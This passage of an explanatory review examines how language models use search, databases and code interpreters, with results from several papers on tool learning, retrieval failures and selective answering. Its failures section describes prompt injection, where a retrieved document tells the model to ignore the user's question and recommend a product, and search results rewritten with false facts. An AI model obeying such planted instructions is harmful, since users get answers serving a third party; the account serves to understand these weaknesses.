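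For the question about Messi's club, a system of this kind would detect that the answer may have changed since pretraining and decide to search. It would then check the date of the article it found and search again if the article was old. A system that searches before every answer does not qualify, because it does not decide whether a search is needed.

An assistant with fixed weights fails the definition's second condition because it never updates its parameters, even if it chooses well between a search engine, a code interpreter and "I don't know". However, the paper's list of strategies describes self-adaptation as a "parameter or prompt update", which might allow such an assistant to qualify. Wang and colleagues accept that many well-known systems meet only three of the four conditions, and count their success as partial evidence. That evidence supports the individual conditions, but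 it doesn't show that a system needs all four.

They have also withdrawn an earlier claim that the agentic approach includes all the others. Choices about pretraining data or architecture shape the model before it receives any question, and no action taken while answering can replace them.

### Looking facts up

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) uses the counting argument for stored answers to show that a model that memorises a database of people needs parameters in proportion to the number of people.

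They then construct a transformer that looks the answer up. Given "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", it identifies the attribute (birthplace) from the fixed wording of the question, starts a database query for it, and completes the query by copying the name from the question. It then copies the value the database returns into the answer. The transformer needs at most eight layers, and its number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, regardless of the number of people. The same parameters also work for every database of this form, whereas a model that memorises needs different parameters for each one.

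The facts still take up storage in the database, but they are easier to correct there. The theorem assumes that the database is complete and accurate, and that copying the name from the question is enough to find the right entry.

To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters on invented people with four attributes each, and looked for the smallest model that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Models that memorised the facts needed about 8.1 more parameters for each additional one. The attributes have 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, so an average fact carries 7.8 bits, and these models stored just under 1 bit per parameter. For models with access to the database, the required size stopped growing once there were about 1,000 facts.

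Below that number, models memorised the facts even though they could query the database. On a new database of people they had not seen, they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. With more facts in training, they learned the general rule for writing a query, which also worked on new databases. The model therefore needed both access to a resource and training data varied enough to teach it how to use that resource.

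Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 of these facts. Memorising the facts lowered scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and the small models lost the most. Learning to query the database left the scores almost unchanged. The models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts the database held.

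The paper attributes the damage partly to limited capacity, but 50,000 facts take up only about 390,000 bits, and an 8-billion-parameter model can store billions of bits. Interference between new and old material is a more likely cause, unless pretraining left almost no spare capacity. The main comparison omits replay, which might have protected the models that memorised.

### Learning to search from the start

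Developers usually teach models to search the web after pretraining, but *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) does it during pretraining. A small annotator model reads ordinary documents and inserts search queries where a search might help to predict the next words, such as between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and the date. An index of 134 million web documents supplies the results. The new model trains to predict the original text and the queries, but not the search results, so it learns to use evidence without having to memorise it.

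The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight sets of factual questions. All the models received search results. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary models used the queries that the search-trained models had written. Scoring differed before and after fine-tuning, so only scores from the same stage are comparable.

| Parameters | Ordinary, before fine-tuning | Search-trained, before fine-tuning | Ordinary, after fine-tuning on searches | Search-trained, after fine-tuning on searches |
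|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 39.4 |

According to the abstract, the search-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters beats or matches an ordinary model with 3.3 billion. It did so with about a fifth of the training compute: the paper reports 4.51 × 10²⁰ operations for the smaller model and 23.5 × 10²⁰ for the larger one. The abstract calls the larger model "FLOP-matched", which suggests equal compute, but only models of the same size had matching budgets. The smaller model's lead before fine-tuning, 30.3% to 23.9%, is therefore more impressive than the abstract implies.

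Most of that advantage disappears once both kinds of model are fine-tuned on many examples of searches. The smaller search-trained model then scored 36.0% and the larger ordinary one 36.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Among models of the same size, the benefit of search pretraining fell from 8–17 points to 2.5–4 points.

Parameters still matter when a model can search. With the same kind of training and search engine, the 3.3-billion-parameter model scored 13 points higher than the 400-million-parameter one after fine-tuning. A larger model may write better queries, understand the results better or already know more of the answers. The search-trained models also did worse than ordinary ones when they had to answer from memory.

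### What a code interpreter adds in theory

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that a code interpreter lets a model solve problems it otherwise could not. Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that assigns each possible input a fixed random string of m bits. If a solution requires the oracle's output, a model with access can query the oracle. The same model without access has to guess, so its probability of writing that solution is smaller by a factor of 2^m (about a million for m = 20).

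This is the guessing bound with M = 2^m possible answers, so the proof is about missing information. A Python interpreter does not contain a random oracle. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealisation of practical hash functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a short, public procedure that a model could in principle carry out in written steps. The proof therefore doesn't show that an interpreter can compute anything that parameters and written reasoning cannot.

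Their second argument, about the number of tokens, is much closer to practice. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write. Writing out the checks at ten tokens each would take 100 million, and the models in their experiments could write at most 16,384. For any fixed token limit, there is a problem size at which the written steps no longer fit but the program still does.

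That is correct for a given algorithm, but a model without an interpreter may use a different one. For example, it can add the whole numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead of one by one. The argument also leaves out the program's running time. And a short program doesn't help if the data are too long. One line of Python can solve a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but unless the million coefficients were already in a file, they would not fit in the budget.

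Only some tools extend what a model can compute. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that carry a fixed number of bits from one token to the next. Such a model can reproduce what any tool with a finite memory does if it has roughly enough extra bits to record the tool's state, so a tool with 1,000 possible states needs about 10 extra bits. By contrast, an unlimited tape that the model can read, write and move along lets a small model imitate any Turing machine. A transformer can reread everything it has written, so written reasoning already gives it much of the benefit that these models get from the tape. For transformers, the main benefits of a code interpreter are that it is exact and uses few tokens.

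### 256 attempts with and without Python

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with a Python interpreter available. They then tested it on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark. The table gives the percentage solved at least once.

| Attempts | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 51.5 |
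| 64 | 78.0 | 62.7 |
| 256 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The model with Python solved as many problems in 8 attempts as the text-only model did in 256. When both had 256 attempts, the model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model didn't, and failed to solve about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did.

These percentages are shares of all 512 problems. The two models compared were probably not equally trained. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model on the same problems for the same number of passes and plot its ordinary accuracy, but in the comparison at 256 attempts they label the model with Python "RL trained" and the other just "Qwen3 8B". If the labels are accurate, the gain combines the effects of the tool and the training.

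Yue and colleagues' results suggest that training on text alone would not have raised pass@256 by much. Cai and colleagues did find that ordinary training greatly improved Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, but the score started very low. Lin and Xu's text-only model solved 86.7% of the same competition within 256 attempts, so Cai and colleagues' low starting score probably reflects a tighter length limit or a different version of the model. The tool is therefore a more likely explanation than training for most of the gain. Testing the trained text-only model with 256 attempts would show whether this is correct.

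The Python interpreter helped with more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how suitable each problem was for a standard algorithm. Even on the least suitable problems, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead of the model without it at 256 attempts. One problem was to count the pairs (m, n), each up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n of another fits in a certain circle. The model used geometry to turn this into an equation, then wrote a short program to test all 10,000 pairs, which is more than a written solution could test within the token limit.

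### How outside resources fail

Wang and colleagues concede that retrieval can return the wrong documents, that tools can produce wrong outputs and that errors can accumulate over several steps. They add that nobody should assume a system is reliable just because its components are.

The first difficulty is that a model has to detect when it needs to search. Ponkshe and colleagues forced a search at the start of every answer, so their results show how well models search and read, but not whether they can detect when a search is needed.

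The quality of the search engine also limits the result. One 400-million-parameter model, trained for longer, averaged 19.8% with keyword search over Wikipedia and educational web pages and 27.7% with a commercial web search, with no change to its parameters. Questions about recent changes were difficult even with search. On FreshQA, a benchmark of current facts, the fine-tuned 3.3-billion-parameter model answered 40% of questions about facts that never change and 10% of those about facts that change fast. Fast-changing facts are the main reason for adding retrieval, but outdated pages often stay online.

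False documents can mislead a model that has learned to rely on its sources. The researchers rewrote search results to support a wrong value, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Albert Einstein's year of birth. After reading such a passage, the 1.4-billion-parameter search-trained model favoured the wrong value by odds of about 4 to 1 on average, compared with about 2 to 1 for an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning. The search-trained model also followed accurate passages more closely, which is why it answered more questions correctly.

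How much a model should trust a retrieved passage depends on how reliably it recalls the fact. Suppose a passage is right 80% of the time, independently of the model's memory. For a fact the model recalls correctly 90% of the time, only the memory is right in 18% of cases and only the passage in 8%, so the model should usually keep its own answer when the two differ. For a fact it recalls correctly 30% of the time, only the memory is right in 6% of cases and only the passage in 56%, so it should follow the passage when they differ.

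Training on perfect evidence does not teach this judgement. Ponkshe and colleagues pretrained a model with search results that always contained the right value. It relied more on its sources than a model that had seen ordinary, imperfect results, but scored lower on single-fact questions when both used an ordinary search engine (9.7% compared with 12.2%).

Besides false statements, a hostile document can contain instructions, for example to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain product. This is called prompt injection. The model reads the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, so it has to infer which instructions to obey. A model that answers from memory isn't exposed to this attack when it answers. Wang and colleagues leave robustness to these attacks for future research.

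Some searches miss the right documents because of how the search engine represents them. Many engines turn the query and each document into vectors and return the documents whose vectors point in the directions closest to the query's. The number of values in each vector limits which combinations of documents can rank highest. With two values per vector, the directions lie on a circle, and the two documents closest to any query are always neighbours on that circle. Ten documents form 45 pairs, but only 10 are neighbours, so no query can return any of the other 35 as its top two. Real engines use hundreds or thousands of values, which loosens the limit, though a large collection also has far more combinations. Keyword search avoids this problem but can miss documents that use different words from the query.

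Questions that need several searches leave more room for error. The fine-tuned 3.3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 41% of PopQA's single-fact questions but only 14% of the two-step questions from MuSiQue. If each step had independently succeeded 41% of the time, both would have succeeded 17% of the time.

### Are these failures easier to see?

Wang and colleagues argue that failures of agentic systems are at least observable. A person can read the retrieved document, check the tool's output and review the steps, whereas a model that hallucinates has "no internal hooks". This is an advantage for code, because anyone can rerun the program that counted the polygons and change it to test a doubtful case.

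Even a model that answers from memory offers some evidence of whether its answer is correct. Haller and colleagues' classifiers, for example, could often tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. Asking the same question several times also reveals some guesses.

Some retrieval failures leave nothing suspicious in the record. If the search misses the crucial document, the record contains only plausible documents that do not mention it. If a retrieved document is false, the answer still agrees with its source, so a check that compares the two will pass, as it would for the invented birth year. A second search might expose the error, but only if the results come from an independent source.

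Tools can also make the reasoning behind an answer worse. According to Megagon, a research laboratory, one study found that tools raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but models without tools won up to 41.5% more often when judges compared the reasoning. The models with tools tended to use the output as a shortcut instead of justifying their answers well. A correct answer with a poor argument is harder to verify, even if every tool call is recorded.

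The important measure is how often someone or something catches the error, which Wang and colleagues do not report for either kind of system. Their point holds best where a check is easy to run and independent of the original answer, as when a program tests a solution to an equation.

### Answering fewer questions

A system that cannot find an answer can still decline to give one. Researchers call this selective prediction. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers x and 0 if it declines, and let L be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong:

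coverage = E[g(x)], selective error = E[g(x) · L] / E[g(x)].

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and can accurately estimate its chance of being right on each. The chance is 98% for 400 of them, 85% for 300, 50% for 200 and 10% for 100. The table shows the results as the system declines to answer more of the uncertain questions. A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 4 or 19 points in the last two columns.

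| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective error | Score, 4 points per error | Score, 19 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 757 | 243 | 24.3% | −215 | −3,860 |
| 90% | 747 | 153 | 17.0% | 135 | −2,160 |
| 70% | 647 | 53 | 7.6% | 435 | −360 |
| 40% | 392 | 8 | 2.0% | 360 | 240 |

Deducting 4 points corresponds to a confidence target of 80%, so the best coverage is 70%. Deducting 19 points raises the target to 95% and lowers the best coverage to 40%.

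All of this depends on whether the system can tell easy questions from hard ones. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, about 24% of the answers it gave would still be wrong, however many questions it declined.

Benchmarks seldom report a whole curve of this kind, but their results allow some estimates. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of AA-Omniscience correctly. Its net score (correct minus wrong) was at most the leader's 33, so it must have answered at least 24% wrongly. Its coverage was therefore at least 81%, and its selective error at least 30%. Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% of the latest version correctly, so its selective error is at most 21%, even if it never declines to answer.

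Recognising a question that has no correct answer is a related skill. FreshQA includes questions with false premises, which a model should reject. After fine-tuning, and with search available, the ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model handled 5.6% of these correctly and the search-trained one 3.2%. The results show that a model can learn to search without learning to reject false premises, but both models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the best models.

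### Does declining count as handling an input?

Under Definition 5, a refusal counts as success if its loss is at most ε. If refusing has zero loss, a model that always says "I don't know" handles every input and there is no ceiling. If refusing has the same loss as a wrong answer, it never brings an input within reach. With ε = 0.05 and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, a refusal counts only if it is no worse than a 5% risk of error. A loss that low may be reasonable for a question about a drug dose that a doctor can look up, but not for someone who needs the locker code.

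Abstention can be a parameter-based method, because a refusal is ordinary text and training can make it more or less likely. Wang and colleagues, however, list it among the actions that methods for adjusting the model cannot express. In Li's tests, the small versions of GPT-5 usually declined hard questions that they could not answer, while GPT-4.1 nearly always guessed. None of these models used outside sources. Passing the question to a person differs from abstaining because the person may supply the missing information.

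### Using a tool is also learned

The same parameters that fail on unfamiliar inputs also determine when a model calls a tool and what it sends. Training can change this behaviour considerably. Lin and Xu tried to make their model use Python earlier by adding a bonus to the reward, but this made training unstable. When every answer in a group was right, only the bonus distinguished them, so training penalised about half of the correct answers for calling Python too late. Adding a small, capped bonus to the advantage instead fixed this. On average, the first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the answer to about 1,000, and calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy stayed the same, so calling a tool earlier and more often does not necessarily improve the answers.

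The choice of reward matters for other tools too. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports that training had to reward both precise calls and task completion, because models rewarded only for precision left tasks unfinished and models rewarded only for completion called tools too often.

Skill with familiar tools may not carry over to new ones. *ToLeaP* (2025) found that language models failed to apply their experience with other tools when learning a new one, and attributed this to shortcuts learned in training. An unfamiliar tool can therefore be out of distribution for the training that taught the model to use tools. Developers can put the tool's documentation in the prompt or train knowledge of the tool into the weights, as *TInR* (2026) does for large collections of tools. The second option brings back the problem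 of updating the parameters when a tool changes.

Even a perfect calculator returns the wrong answer if the model enters the wrong numbers. To multiply two twenty-digit numbers, the model must copy 40 digits into the call. If it miscopies one digit in a thousand, about 4% of the calls will contain a mistake.
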